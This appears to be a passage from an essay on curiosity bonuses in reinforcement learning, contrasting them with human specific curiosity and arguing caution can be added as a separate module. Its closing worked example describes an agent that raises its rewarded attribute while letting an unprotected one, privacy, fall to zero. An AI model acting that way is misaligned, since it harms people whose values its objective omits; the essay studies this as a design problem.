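An intrinsic reward may not reproduce even the raw drive. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. It directs people toward an answer, ends once they have it, and lapses if something else takes their attention. People also seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels, and their curiosity builds on what they already know.

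Ady and colleagues cite several experiments. In one, researchers put a trivia question beside a lift and told people the answer was in the stairwell, and more people used the stairs. In another, people who had failed to solve a puzzle were more willing to do extra work for the solution straight away than 24 hours later.

Most intrinsic rewards are instead given for reaching a state, so the agent gets nothing for a new state until it has already seen it, and the reward may then draw it back. A reader who has finished a mystery looks for another book, but an agent with a count bonus earns 1 for reading the last page, 0.71 for reading it again and 0.58 for a third reading. Ady and colleagues conclude that there is a "poor alignment" between intrinsic-reward methods and biological curiosity. If they are right, designers who add a novelty bonus install a substitute for curiosity rather than one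 part of the human value.

This criticism applies to some bonuses more than others. Information gain stops once the agent has its answer, so opening the sealed box a second time would earn nothing. Agents that plan ahead can also seek out uncertainty before they encounter it, which Ady and colleagues recognize as progress.

The five properties also don't support the idea that curiosity is inseparable from other values. Ady and colleagues call the properties modular. They built a simple agent with three of them and tested what happened when they removed each one. They wrote some of the agent's rules by hand because nobody yet knows how to make a machine detect specific gaps in its knowledge on its own.

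None of the five properties of specific curiosity involves danger. Ady and colleagues mention research showing that people will accept pain or risk to satisfy their curiosity. A machine that reproduced specific curiosity perfectly would therefore still need a separate source of caution.

### Caution as a separate module

ActSafe is good evidence that designers can add caution separately, since its agent explored widely and still kept to the constraint. Its designers roughly followed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation to protect what the reward omits and let the agent improve the rest. They did not need a complete theory of human values or a wise agent to do this.

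The parts have to work together. A bonus and a penalty for the same uncertainty can cancel out, and caution without curiosity kept the robot hand from learning its task. These are engineering problems and don't show that the parts are inseparable.

A defender of the fragility argument can reply that people still supplied the value missing from the agent's reward. The researchers who built ActSafe could decide what counted as harm because they already had the rest of human values, and an agent that asks a mentor depends on the mentor's values.

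This reply shows why separate modules protect only what people include in them, though it does not show that such modules fail. Suppose Neth's example has a third attribute, privacy, which also starts at 3, and the resource limit rises from 20 to 28 to make room for it. The starting utility is 9. A designer holds safety at 3 but forgets privacy. The agent then raises discovery to 4.25 and lets privacy fall to 0, so utility drops to 7.25 even though safety is unchanged.
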